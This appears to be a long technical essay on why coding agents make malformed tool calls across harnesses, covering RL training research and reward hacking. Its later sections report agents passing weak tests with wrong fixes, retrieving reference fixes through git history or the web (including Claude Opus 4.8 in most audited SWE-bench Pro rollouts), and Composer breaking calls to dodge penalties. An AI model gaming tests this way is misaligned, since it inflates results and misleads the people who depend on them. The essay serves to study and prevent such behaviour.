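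The short sessions had no errors, which does not fit well with a general loss of the ability to follow schemas. However, Opus 4.8 has also had some trouble outside Pi. One Claude Code user reported that the model began to produce malformed calls after five to ten turns in conversations with many calls to external tools, and that switching to Opus 4.7 in the same session solved the problem. Those calls may have failed for a different reason, but long conversation histories triggered both problems.

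Not all new models show this trend. Ronacher tested every available OpenAI Codex model except version 5.6 and found no similar regression. However, OpenAI's harmony format marks the body of a call as JSON, which lets a server switch on constrained decoding at that point. Some of the difference may therefore come from decoding rather than training.

The error rate clearly depends on the transcript, but training could still be a cause, because a long agentic session may bring out a trained habit. A useful test would be to run an older and a newer model many times from the same history, with thinking blocks handled the same way. If both failed equally often, the errors would not be specific to the newer model.

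Pi's later release notes raise the possibility of an incomplete schema. In November 2026, according to Releasebot, Pi's developers fixed a fault in the schemas they sent to Anthropic without strict mode, which had omitted the rule against extra arguments. JSON Schema allows extra keys unless a schema forbids them. The source code in *How to Build a Harness* likewise lists an entry's two permitted keys without excluding others. The release note does not include the date the fault began, but if it already existed in July, Pi was rejecting calls that were valid under the schema Claude received.

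Faults of this sort can cause bad calls. An earlier fix on the same list was for a case where Pi dropped some definitions from schemas and Claude then sent wrong arguments, such as a JSON string where the tool needed an object. If older models also received the incomplete schema, it would not explain the difference between generations. But it would mean that the newer models were adding keys that the prompt permitted, which is a much milder fault than ignoring a stated rule. The strict mode result would also be harder to interpret if turning strict mode on added the missing rule to the prompt as well as enforcing it.

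Some commenters on the post suspected that Anthropic had done this on purpose to make competing harnesses less efficient. Anthropic has a commercial interest in Claude Code working best with its models, but a side effect of training would also hurt other harnesses most, so the pattern of errors is not evidence of intent. Intent is less likely because Anthropic offers other harnesses a strict mode that removed the errors. Even without strict mode, Pi's error message usually leads the model to a valid call, so the errors would be a weak form of lock-in.

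### Strict mode in practice

Constrained decoding should lower the quality of the edits very little in the calls Ronacher inspected, because the model has already written the text of the edit by the time strict mode blocks an extra key.

The losses measured in small Qwen and other open-weight models arose because the constraint interfered with the decision whether to call a tool. In Pi's case, the model has already decided to call the tool, and the edit is usually right.

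Strict mode could still hide a misunderstanding. If a model adds `in_file` to target a different file, blocking the key produces a valid call whose `path` still refers to the wrong file. Pi will probably fail to find the old text there, and its error message will not mention the intended file. Ronacher had been sceptical of constrained decoding because it might affect quality. He still thinks the concern can be justified, but this case made him considerably more favourable to strict tool calls.

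The practical problems turned out to be larger. Pi 0.84.2 introduced strict mode as an experimental option for four basic tools: read, bash, edit and write. Releasebot's later entries show what happened as Pi used it more widely:

| Provider or model | Problem with strict tools | Pi's response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Rejects requests whose grammar is too large, or that have too many strict tools or unions (arguments with alternative types) | Retries with the optional strict tools made non-strict |
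| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Rejects requests with too many strict tools | Retries in the same way |
| OpenAI | Rejects a schema if any part of it lacks a type | Sends that tool without strict mode |
| Mistral Large 4 | Tool calls stalled for minutes | Turns strict tools off by default |

Initially, Pi retried when Claude rejected the strict tools, but then offered them again on the next request, so every turn began with a failure. Since November, Pi has remembered the rejection for the rest of the session.

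A user who connects many external tools may exceed Anthropic's limits. Pi then sends the edit tool without strict mode, unless the tool is set to require it. This fallback keeps the agent running, but invented keys can return in that session even though the user has strict mode switched on.

A valid call can also contain invented values. GPT, Grok and MAI-Code models that Pi reached through GitHub Copilot filled in optional arguments they should have left out, sometimes with empty strings and sometimes with invented values. Pi's developers fixed this in November.

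### Error messages, repairs and familiar tools

Without strict mode, Pi rejects an invalid call and returns an error message with the reason. If each attempt had a 20% chance of failing, an edit would take 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25 attempts on average. The true average is probably lower because the error message makes another failure less likely. But each retry requires another request, and the model may have to write several hundred tokens of code again because of one extra key.

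Clearer messages can make those retries more successful. Since November, Pi's validation errors have put the argument first, as in "limit: expected number, got string". Its scripting tool now suggests the nearest match for a name that does not exist, such as `tools.bash` when a model tries `tools.Bash`. A developer commenting on Ronacher's post reported that Claude misused his own tool once in every session, then called it correctly after reading a message with instructions. The correction lasts only while the message remains in the conversation, so the model may need it again after the harness compacts the history.

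A harness could also drop the extra key and make the edit. This would have worked for the calls in Ronacher's sample, and it avoids another request. However, the key may carry information the edit needs. Removing `requireUnique` is harmless if the tool already requires a unique match, but if `oldText2` contained real text, removing it would discard part of the change, and the harness would report success for an incomplete edit.

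Pi has already had trouble with this kind of repair. When the JSON in a call was malformed, Pi sometimes ran the call with only the arguments it had read before the error. According to Releasebot, such calls have failed since October, and Pi shows the model the raw arguments it sent. A compromise is to repair a call only when the intended call is clear, and to mention the correction in the tool's result. The work then continues without another request, and the model can still correct itself in later calls.

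Developers can also give each model a tool that resembles the one it was trained to use. In a note on *Better Models*, Simon Willison pointed out that OpenAI trains its models to use Codex's `apply_patch` tool, while Claude's edit tool works by search and replace. He asked whether harnesses such as Pi should offer several edit tools and choose one to suit the model. The *pi anthropic text editor* extension does this for Claude. In requests to Anthropic, it replaces Pi's read, write and edit tools with the text editor tool that Anthropic documents, and adds instructions for using it.

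If Ronacher is right, though, the documented editor is the wrong one to copy, because Claude Code does not follow its format. Pi would have to copy Claude Code's schema instead, which Anthropic does not document and can change at any time. Supporting several edit tools also makes it harder to switch models mid-session, since the history would contain calls to a tool that the new model does not have.

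Pi could drop its edit tool and let models change files through the shell, so there would be no `edits` array to which a model could add a key. But a wrong option or a badly quoted line of code would be caught only when the harness ran the command. Claude Code has already replaced its separate search tools with shell commands, as Thariq Shihipar told Willison.

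## Training coding agents on one harness or several

Models fine-tuned on rollouts from one harness often solve far fewer tasks in another. This supports the general idea behind Ronacher's suspicion about Claude and Pi, that training can adapt a model to one tool interface. However, most of the experiments measured solved tasks, and only a few counted bad tool calls. Those few suggest the interface also affects how often models make bad calls, especially weaker models.

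### Reinforcement learning in four harnesses

Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, in four harnesses: Aider, OpenHands, Qwen Code and SWE-agent. They first used supervised fine-tuning on successful rollouts from all four, then applied GRPO to 5,543 recorded rollouts on 183 tasks. They tested the models on the 500 GitHub issues of SWE-bench Verified, both in the four training harnesses and in weak-ReAct, a minimal harness kept out of training.

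The researchers tried two ways of grouping rollouts for GRPO to compare. The "Within" variant compares only rollouts from the same harness, while "Cross" pools rollouts from all four harnesses. Suppose a task has four successful rollouts in OpenHands and four failures in Aider. Within gives all eight an advantage of zero, because the rewards in each group are identical. Under Cross, the rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the OpenHands rollouts get +1 and the Aider rollouts get −1.

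Cross therefore learns from rollouts that Within does not use, which made up 55.1% of the data. But it may also reinforce behaviors that help only in OpenHands. The table shows the percentage of issues each model solved, with two attempts per issue in the training harnesses and four in weak-ReAct.

| Model | Aider | OpenHands | Qwen Code | SWE-agent | Mean of the four | weak-ReAct (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
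| Before training | 2.59 | 8.13 | 7.44 | 4.04 | 5.55 | 4.07 |
| Supervised | 1.97 | 8.53 | 7.44 | 4.85 | 5.70 | 4.01 |
| Within | 1.66 | 10.24 | 6.94 | 5.86 | 6.18 | 4.11 |
| Cross | 2.70 | 10.34 | 7.44 | 5.35 | 6.46 | 4.73 |

Reinforcement learning raised the mean solve rate in the training harnesses by 0.48 percentage points with Within and 0.77 with Cross. Even the larger gain could be due to chance, since its confidence interval includes zero after correction for multiple comparisons. The differences between harnesses were much larger. Averaged over the study's six versions of the model, the solve rate was 2.14% in Aider and 9.27% in OpenHands.

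Cross looks slightly better in weak-ReAct, but its lead over the supervised model shrank to 0.13 points when the researchers doubled the number of attempts. Over three training runs with different random seeds, Cross beat Within by an average of only 0.16 points. However, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit, because with four attempts per issue it could reliably detect only differences of at least 1.2 points, more than a quarter of the model's solve rate in weak-ReAct.

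The study also has no model trained in a single harness, so it cannot show whether training in several harnesses transfers better.

### Action patterns

Le and colleagues also examined what the agents did. A program labelled each turn by its main action, such as searching, editing or testing, and the researchers compared the resulting frequencies using Jensen–Shannon divergence. This measures how far two distributions P and Q lie from their average M:

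JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = ½ (P + Q).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. In bits, the result ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no action. If an agent divides its turns equally between searching and editing, a shift to 55% and 45% gives a result of about 0.002 bits, and a shift to 95% and 5% gives about 0.21.

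The same model's action patterns differed by 0.17 to 0.35 bits between harnesses, while those of the supervised model and Cross differed by only 0.0003 to 0.0029 bits in the same harness. The comparison excludes Aider because its transcripts contain no tool calls to label.

The harness therefore affected an agent's mix of actions much more than the extra reinforcement learning did. Some of this effect is unavoidable, because an agent can only use a planning tool if the harness offers one. But the result is evidence against a simple version of narrow adaptation, in which the model repeats the same routine in every harness.

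The result is weaker evidence about what training can do. The supervised model had already learned from all four harnesses, and reinforcement learning seems, from the training logs, to have changed its token probabilities very little. A longer or more intensive run might have changed its behaviour more.

Action frequencies also don't measure how often calls are malformed, because an edit with an invented key and a valid edit both count as edits. Solve rates have a similar limitation, since agents often recover from bad calls.

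### Moving a model to an unfamiliar harness

*Orchard* (2026) reports results for models that were each fine-tuned on rollouts from a single harness, either OpenHands or mini-SWE-agent, which is about 100 lines long and only runs shell commands. The models solved 53.5–57.9% of issues in the harness they were trained in, but 19.0–28.0% in the other. The paper attributes the drop to differences in call format, the structure of tool results and conventions about turns, although solve rates alone cannot separate these causes.

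In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) ran published models in four harnesses. SWE-Lego and Nebius were trained on OpenHands rollouts, Nex-N1 on rollouts in several formats, and SERA came from another pipeline. The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified issues the models solved.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, the base model | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
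| SWE-Lego, from Qwen3-32B | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| SERA, from Qwen3-32B | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| Nex-N1, from Qwen3-32B | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, the base model | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius, from Qwen3-30B-A3B | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

The fine-tuned models' scores vary by more points between harnesses than the base models' scores do, and Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes the differences. But the fine-tuned models also score higher in OpenHands, so they can lose more points elsewhere. Qwen3-32B loses 72% of its OpenHands score in mini-SWE-agent, while the three models fine-tuned from it lose between 29% and 69%. Outside OpenHands, the fine-tuned models beat their base models in eleven of twelve comparisons. Most of what they learned was therefore useful in other harnesses too.

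The exception is SWE-Lego, which scored 10 points below its base model in OpenCode, an open-source harness. OpenCode's parser could not read SWE-Lego's call format, so most rollouts contained no action the harness could execute. This is the study's most direct example of a trained call format failing in another harness. A parser that recognised the format might have fixed the problem without changing the model.

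*CoTrace* (2026) describes a similar loss. In mini-SWE-agent, a model solved 34.7% of a smaller set of GitHub issues before training and 24.7% after supervised training. With a harness developed alongside it, the supervised model solved 35.0%, and the number of rollouts that ended without a patch fell from 155 to 64. That harness was probably also better in general, since the other two versions of the model improved with the harnesses developed alongside them.

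Training in several harnesses does not guarantee transfer, as Nex-N1's scores in OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent show. Training in one harness can still help in others. Thangarajah and colleagues fine-tuned a model on Claude Code rollouts for 576 tasks, each with an explicit plan, and found consistent gains in harnesses not used in training.

Le and colleagues summarise an experiment with another system, OpenForgeRL, that shows both effects on a benchmark for personal assistants. Training in a harness called ZeroClaw raised a model's score in Codex by 4.6 points over the base model, while training in three harnesses, including Codex, raised it by 20.3 points.

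### Changing the tools and keeping the model

If bad calls come only from adaptation during training, a model that knows all the tools equally well should make about as many bad calls with one as with another. No one has tested such a model, but two studies changed the tools while keeping each model's weights fixed.

In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) built six interfaces that gave agents similar capabilities. One offered only a shell. Another, which they call Atomic, added simple tools for searching, viewing, replacing text and creating files. The others added natural-language search, a hypothesis tracker or a scratchpad, or replaced the shell with Python. Three models each attempted 65 issues ten times per interface, a total of 11,700 rollouts.

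Overall solve rates were similar, but Atomic made success more consistent. The researchers estimated the chance that nine attempts at the same issue would all succeed. If a model solves an issue in c of its ten attempts, the estimate is

C(c, 9) / C(10, 9),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Ten successes give 1, nine give 0.1, and fewer give 0. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the weakest of the three models, the average over all issues rose from 0.020 with the shell to 0.094 with Atomic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 0.252 to 0.283.

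Xu and colleagues also counted errors per rollout. With Atomic, Qwen3-Coder's malformed commands fell from 0.96 to 0.01, and edits that left the program broken fell from 1.64 to 0.19. But calls with a wrong target, such as a nonexistent file, rose from 0.52 to 0.97. They suggest that the stricter tools reveal mistakes that a shell command might hide.

Like constrained decoding, simpler tools can therefore correct the form of a call but not its target. Kimi K2.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had little to gain from them, because they averaged only 0.35 and 0.54 errors of all kinds per rollout with the shell. These averages are per rollout rather than per call, so they also depend on how many calls each interface requires.

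In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that some models do better with fewer tools. They gave Mistral Medium 3.5 and three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 either the shell alone or a full set of eight tools for files, search, the web and the shell. They kept planning, context management and the main execution loop fixed, and measured the percentage of tasks solved.

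| Model | SWE-bench Verified, full set | SWE-bench Verified, shell | Terminal-Bench, full set | Terminal-Bench, shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2 | 10.2 | 13.5 | 3.4 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0 | 42.4 | 28.1 | 23.6 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8 | 69.4 | 44.9 | 50.6 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6 | 45.4 | 37.1 | 43.8 |

The smallest Nemotron provides the clearest evidence of hallucinated tool calls. In 66% of its shell-only rollouts on Terminal-Bench, it called tools that the harness did not offer, and the rollout then ended. The average rollout shrank from 71 turns to 15. Fan and colleagues attribute these calls to patterns from training, which is plausible because they had also removed references to the missing tools from the instructions.

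The comparison has two weaknesses. The tools alone do not account for every difference in solve rate, because the full tool set also checked edited Python files for errors and stopped the model from changing a file it had not read. The researchers also ran each setting only once per task, and Terminal-Bench has just 89 tasks. On that benchmark, the difference between the two tool sets was statistically significant only for the smallest model.

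### Narrow adaptation or a harder interface

A hard interface should cause trouble even for models that have not trained in another harness. In the study by Le and colleagues, Qwen3-8B did worst in Aider and best in OpenHands before the study's reinforcement learning began. That training therefore did not cause the pattern, though the model's developers may have exposed it to tools like those in OpenHands.

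Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, provide stronger evidence that some tools are easier to use. During reinforcement learning, they let a second model redesign the agent's tools and tested each proposal on the current agent before training with it. The first proposal with dedicated reading, search and editing tools raised the success rate by a relative 13.7%. The agent had not yet trained with these tools, so adaptation to them during this training cannot explain the gain. With the editing tools, the agent did not have to write shell commands that can fail because of quoting or syntax errors.

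After training, removing the evolved tools and the automatic feedback that came with them lowered performance by up to 7.7 percentage points. That drop is harder to interpret because the agent by then had both better tools and practice using them.

The evidence does not show that the same interfaces are harder for every model. The largest Nemotron did better with the shell alone, while the smallest did much worse with it. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated many runs unchanged to measure chance variation. No harness was consistently best, and switching harnesses changed the outcome of about as many tasks as repeating a run with the same harness.

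Some pairings of model and harness stood out. On the larger of two task sets, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. The lower score coincided with responses that hit the output limit and that OpenCode did not continue, so it may have little to do with how well the model knows the tools.

Narrow adaptation better explains losses that appear after training, such as SWE-Lego's in OpenCode. It also fits the smallest Nemotron's calls to tools it was not offered, although that experiment did not vary training. Both models are small by current standards. The 550B Nemotron had no comparable collapse, so more capable models may adapt more easily to an unfamiliar interface. The Pi case is unusual because the newer and stronger Claude models made the errors. How much a model has trained on one interface may matter more than its size, but these experiments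 did not vary the two separately.

Judged by the number of tasks solved, newer models seem to transfer well between harnesses. DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), claims that the model's abilities carry over to harnesses with different prompts and tools. Liu and Han largely confirmed this on 445 tasks, where their intervals ruled out a difference of more than 3.2 points between any two harnesses. On the 45 hardest tasks, however, the model scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent.

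Claude Opus 5.5 solved 95.1% of 391 tasks in Claude Code, 93.4% in OpenCode and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent. The difference could reflect a small advantage in Anthropic's own harness, though the model did slightly better in the other two on the 45 hardest tasks. These scores do not rule out errors like those in Pi, because models usually recover from them.

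## Arctic-SWE: training with parsers that repair broken calls

Ronacher saw Claude Code repair malformed calls, but he could only infer that the same repairs happened in training. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied such repairs in open training software, where they could see and change the rules. They trained a small coding agent under increasingly strict rules about malformed calls. Under the lenient rules, its performance eventually collapsed. The collapses stopped only when the rules applied to the model's raw output instead of the parser's corrected version. This result makes it more plausible that training that tolerates malformed calls can damage tool calling, though Claude's errors in Pi are of a different kind.

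### The stress test

The model was Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight reasoning model with about 4 billion parameters. Its harness offered two tools, one for shell commands and one for replacing text in files. A rollout could last up to 100 turns. The tasks came from R2E-Gym, a public collection built from the commit histories of Python projects. Each task has an issue to fix, tests that determine the reward, and a reference fix.

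The researchers picked 160 tasks that the model had solved at least once in four attempts before training. They then trained it on those tasks for more than 200 epochs (passes through the set) in the longest run. With a sound training procedure, the model should be able to memorise 160 solvable tasks. According to Snowflake, the cloud data company that led the project, supervised fine-tuning is easy to check this way, because failure to memorise a small training set points to a bug. Reinforcement learning for long agent tasks had no equivalent routine check.

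Liu and colleagues also explain why forgetting matters outside the test. If a model learns to solve tasks at rate g and loses that ability at rate d, its success rate settles at

g / (g + d).

If it forgets a quarter as fast as it learns, it never gets beyond 80%, even on tasks it is able to solve.

They began with two public training recipes, which they adapted to their model. Both reached a success rate of about 70%. SkyRL, which pauses training while the model generates new rollouts, then fell to 36% within two updates and recovered. Prime-RL, which generates rollouts and updates the model at the same time, collapsed by epoch 11. The researchers built their own recipe on Prime-RL and changed it in steps:

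| Training rules | Success rate on the 160 tasks |
|---|---|
| Public Prime-RL recipe | Rises to about 70%, collapses by epoch 11 |
| No reward after an invalid call, checked after parsing | Levels off at 74.5%, collapses from epoch 42 |
| The same check, plus one on the raw output | No collapse; about 80%, with a peak of 87.3% |
| Both checks, plus fixes to the training system | 93.0% in epochs 100–150, 95.8% in epochs 200–230 |

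The Prime-RL recipe did not penalise a malformed call if the harness helped the model recover, for instance with a hint about the syntax. If the agent went on to solve the task, the malformed call was rewarded too. The first change ended a rollout at its first invalid call and gave it a reward of zero. It also required the agent to submit its work explicitly, and ended rollouts that repeated a call or ran out of turns or tokens. The later collapse therefore can't be attributed to the format rule alone.

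This check ran only on calls the parser had already converted, so a malformed call that the parser had repaired passed as valid. The model was having trouble with format when the run collapsed at epoch 42. The second change closed the gap in the check by testing the tokens the model had written, including the reasoning block, the markers around the call and the tags inside it.

The remaining changes were to the training system. The software that generated rollouts and the software that updated the model assigned slightly different probabilities to the same tokens, and storing some values at higher precision more than halved the discrepancy. The researchers also recomputed cached results after each update so that rollouts in progress would not continue from an older model's calculations. Finally, they spread requests more evenly across the six inference engines. One engine had been handling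 186 requests while the others had 8 each, and the rollouts it delayed were often too old to use by the time they finished.

These system faults do not explain the earlier collapses, because the first two setups both collapsed again when the researchers repeated them with the system fixes in place. The check after parsing therefore failed in two separate runs, which is useful because most of the paper's comparisons rely on a single run. The paper also mentions a repeat of the raw-output check that stayed below 60%, which is puzzling because it describes its most successful setup as that same check with the same system fixes.

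### Thirteen malformed calls

To find out how common lenient parsing is, Liu and colleagues wrote 13 malformed calls and ran them through the training software of four public frameworks. Each call was a request to run `ls`, which lists a folder's contents, and had one flaw, such as a missing marker, text after the call, or another call nested inside it. SkyRL uses a simpler call format, in which only ten of the flaws have an equivalent.

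| Training software | Malformed calls that still ran |
|---|---|
| Prime-RL | 8 of 13 |
| SkyRL | 7 of 10 |
| slime | 10 of 13 |
| miles | 10 of 13 |
| Arctic-SWE, check after parsing | 6 of 13 |
| Arctic-SWE, with the raw-output check | 0 of 13 |

Most of the repairs kept the intended command. But when a call gave the command parameter twice, the parsers for this format kept the last value and ran `rm -rf build`, which deletes a folder, instead of `ls`.

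None of the four frameworks lowered the reward for a flawed call, because the reward depended only on the final tests. Prime-RL and miles train on the tokens the model wrote, so a successful rollout reinforces any flaws in them. SkyRL rebuilds each turn with the chat template before training, which corrects flaws in the reasoning block, so it does not reinforce those.

The test shows which flaws the software tolerates, but not how often a model makes them. The researchers do not report how often each flaw occurred before the collapse at epoch 42. Those counts would show whether the model had drifted towards the six flaws that the first check let through.

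Some reward rules are lenient by design. *Tool-R0* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, awards up to 1 point for format: 0.3 for the right tag, 0.3 if a "relaxed loader" can parse the contents, and 0.4 if the parsed contents include at least one call in standard form. A malformed call may earn the full point if the loader can parse it. The partial scores are meant to give the model something to learn from before it can write correct calls.

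### How a repaired call earns reward

Suppose an agent makes four attempts at the shopping-cart correction. The first contains a malformed call, which the parser repairs. The first two attempts pass the tests and the others fail, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.5. Under GRPO, the first rollout's advantage is

(1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1.

Training therefore makes the malformed call more likely, along with everything else the model wrote in that rollout.

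Now suppose the rollout with the malformed call gets a reward of zero, so the four rewards are 0, 1, 0 and 0. As in the earlier GRPO example with one success in four, each failure gets an advantage of about −0.58, so training makes the malformed call less likely. Arctic-SWE does not divide by the standard deviation, so there the advantage of the rollout with the malformed call changes from +0.5 to −0.25.

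With a reward of zero, a rollout with a malformed call scores the same as one that makes valid calls but fails the task. In their later, longer runs, Liu and colleagues gave rollouts with malformed calls a reward of −1. The rewards in the example are then −1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean is zero, so in Arctic-SWE's version the malformed rollout still gets −1 and the other two failures get 0, and training discourages only the malformed one. The lower reward also removes an incentive to break calls. Without it, if longer rollouts are penalized, an agent can score higher by breaking a call on its second turn than by working through a hundred turns and failing. Cursor's Composer model had a related problem, breaking calls to avoid a penalty.

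If malformed calls never affect success, the updates that make them more likely and those that make them less likely roughly cancel out over many groups, as with the invented keys in Pi. The advantage of +1 therefore does not mean that training favours malformed calls overall.

Drift could explain why the model got worse. With nothing to correct it, the rate of malformed calls can rise by chance until the model makes errors that the parser cannot repair and the rewards disappear. This would fit the long plateau before the collapse at epoch 42, but Liu and colleagues did not test it. If it is right, it fills a gap in Ronacher's account, because a harness that tolerates errors could then make them more frequent over time as well as preserve existing ones.

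### The effect on new tasks

When the researchers applied their full recipe to 3,606 R2E-Gym tasks instead of 160, the model's score on 483 issues from SWE-bench Verified rose from 47.4% to 62.0%. It is not clear how much of this gain came from the format checks, because the researchers did not repeat the run without those checks. Their comparisons on the larger set varied other settings, such as numerical precision and length penalties.

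Results from a larger model provide some evidence that format matters for new tasks. NVIDIA's *Two-Stage SWE RL for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking* describes a first training stage with single tool calls, followed by reinforcement learning on whole tasks. The first stage raised the benchmark score from 23.6% to 30.4%. After the second, the best version scored only 31.2%. NVIDIA attributes the early gain to better call formatting, because fewer runs ended with no patch or with one that could not be applied.

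But more working calls do not always improve results. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) reports an experiment on the opposite fault, in which a parser failed to pass on a 7B model's calls during training. With a repaired parser, the model executed tools 16,844 times in training, yet the number of held-out tasks it solved went from 430 to 427. The experiment was a single run on a small budget and could have missed a modest gain.

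### Rewards for wrong fixes

A well-formed call can still be bad if the model uses it for reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. In coding tasks, the simplest way to do this is to exploit a weak test.

Liu and colleagues checked 17,861 tasks from three public collections. All had passed the standard validation, in which the tests must fail on the original code and pass on the reference fix. This validation does not check whether the tests also accept a wrong fix. The researchers had an agent write plausible wrong fixes for each task and score them with the tests used in training. In 5,351 tasks, or 30%, at least one wrong fix earned full reward.

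In one example, the task was to rename the class `EnumMeta` to `EnumType`. The agent instead added the line `EnumType = EnumMeta`, which only gives the class a second name, and all 20 tests passed. In another, the issue concerned a function that should invert a black-and-white image. The only test called the function and ignored the result, so returning the image unchanged was enough to pass. In 3,143 tasks, the tests also rejected a correct fix that differed from the reference.

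The 30% describes what the tests would accept if an agent looked for a weakness in them. Such figures depend heavily on which model writes the attacks. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026), the tests for 22% of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks accepted a wrong patch when Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the attacks, and 58% did when Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote them.

Rajan also examined 873 rollouts that had passed their tests and become training data for an earlier coding model. A language model reviewed them and judged that only 6.9% contained a wrong fix. In a second set, from R2E-Gym, the figure was 5.4%. However, these agents had not been trained against the same tests for hundreds of updates. Reinforcement learning gives a model many chances to find a weakness in the tests and exploit it repeatedly.

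Weak tests seem to harm training. Liu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 4,889 of the tasks, then trained one model with the old tests and one with the new. The model trained with the stronger tests scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 updates, while the other never scored above 55.5% in 350 updates. The size of the effect probably depends on the tasks, since Rajan cites an experiment on short programming problems in which leaky tests changed the held-out score by only 0.2 points.

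### Looking up the answer

An agent can also look up the fix instead of solving the problem. Many training environments contain the project's full git history, the record of every change to its code. Because the bug comes from an old version of the project, this history includes the later change that fixed it. The agent can find that change with `git log --all`, without an internet connection.

In a Qwen3.5-9B training run with this history available, the share of rollouts that searched it rose from about 5% at update 10 to 99% by update 200. Liu and colleagues associate the searches with an increase of 0.30 in mean reward. They now delete the history and block the network in training and testing. The deletion can fail without an error message, and one earlier run continued for 240 updates before they noticed the history was still there.

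Training strengthens these searches because a successful one earns reward that the model might not get otherwise, whereas it merely doesn't penalize repaired calls. The two problems also need different remedies. Constrained decoding and format checks address malformed calls, such as one with a missing bracket, but they don't stop `git log --all`, which is a valid command. Deleting the history addresses only the searches.

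Frontier models take the same shortcut when developers test them. In June 2026, the coding company Cursor published an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified (Jain, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*). A language model read 731 rollouts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, without knowing which had succeeded. Opus had found the published fix on the web and reproduced it almost word for word in 57% of them, and had taken it from the git history in 9%. It had retrieved the answer in 63% of the successful rollouts.

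Jain then repeated the benchmark with the history removed and internet access restricted. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Opus had retrieved the answer in roughly 400 of its successes on the 731 tasks, but it lost only about 100 successes under the restrictions, so it could apparently have solved most of those 400 tasks unaided.

Older Claude models gained much less from open access. On a second benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, the difference between open and restricted runs at the highest effort setting was 0.3 points for Opus 4.6, 4.3 for Opus 4.7 and 9.1 for Opus 4.8. The GPT models generally had smaller gaps, which did not grow from version to version. Jain notes that prompt wording also matters, and that Opus tried more shortcuts when told to work without stopping.

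Such retrieval has made the benchmark less useful for comparing models. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June after finding that some models had copied fixes from commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Newer Claude models behaved worse than older ones, as newer models also did in Pi. The cause could be training in environments that leak the answer, or a better general ability to find things. Liu and colleagues have some evidence that ability is the cause. With the history and network open, a 27B Qwen model took a shortcut in 19 of 60 SWE-bench Pro attempts, while the 9B model, without training that rewarded shortcuts, took them much less often. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, blames training, and reports that nearly every frontier model tested searched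 for the answer on hard tasks even when none was available. In everyday work, such searches are mostly wasted calls because nobody has fixed the bug yet.

### From a 4B model to Claude

The Arctic-SWE experiments support one part of Ronacher's explanation well. They show that widely used training software lets a model earn full reward for malformed calls, and that adding a check after the parser does not solve the problem. It is also plausible that companies train models in the harness they sell. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this for two coding models from the company Poolside. Their reinforcement learning uses the production harness, so any change to the product also changes the training.

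The errors are less alike. All 13 test calls have flaws in the markup of Qwen's call format, and none adds an argument that the tool does not have, which is the error Opus 4.8 makes in some edits. A raw-output check of the same kind would accept a call with an invented key as long as the tags around it were correct. The outcomes also differ, since the 4B model stopped solving tasks it had mastered, while Opus 4.8 solves most of its tasks.

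Model size may also affect how well a model retains the output format. In the longer runs, Liu and colleagues stopped training a model on a task once it had solved the task in all eight rollouts, and later tested it on those tasks again. Between updates 350 and 500, the number of R2E-Gym rollouts that ended in malformed or cut-off output rose from 3 to 28 out of 1,200 for the 4B model, but stayed at 1 for the 9B model. Both models had trained with the −1 penalty for such output. If larger models generally retain a format better, a result from a 4B model overstates the risk for a model the size of Claude.

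Developers of stronger models may also penalise malformed calls already. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) lists one reward for valid, well-formed calls and another for keeping calls out of the reasoning block, both separate from the reward for solving the task. Anthropic has not said whether it does anything similar. It could find out how far the comparison holds by running Liu and colleagues' test on its own training software, including calls with invented keys, and checking which flawed calls still run and whether they reduce the model's reward.

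## Cursor's Composer and calls broken to avoid a penalty

In Arctic-SWE, a malformed call could earn full reward because the parser repaired it. Cursor's coding model, Composer, instead learned to break calls to avoid a bad score, because Cursor discarded training samples that contained an invalid call. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe this failure in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, along with a related one in which Composer put off risky edits by asking questions. Both cases show that a reward with a gap in it can teach bad calls, but they don't show that models call tools badly because their rewards are short-term.

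### Training on live sessions

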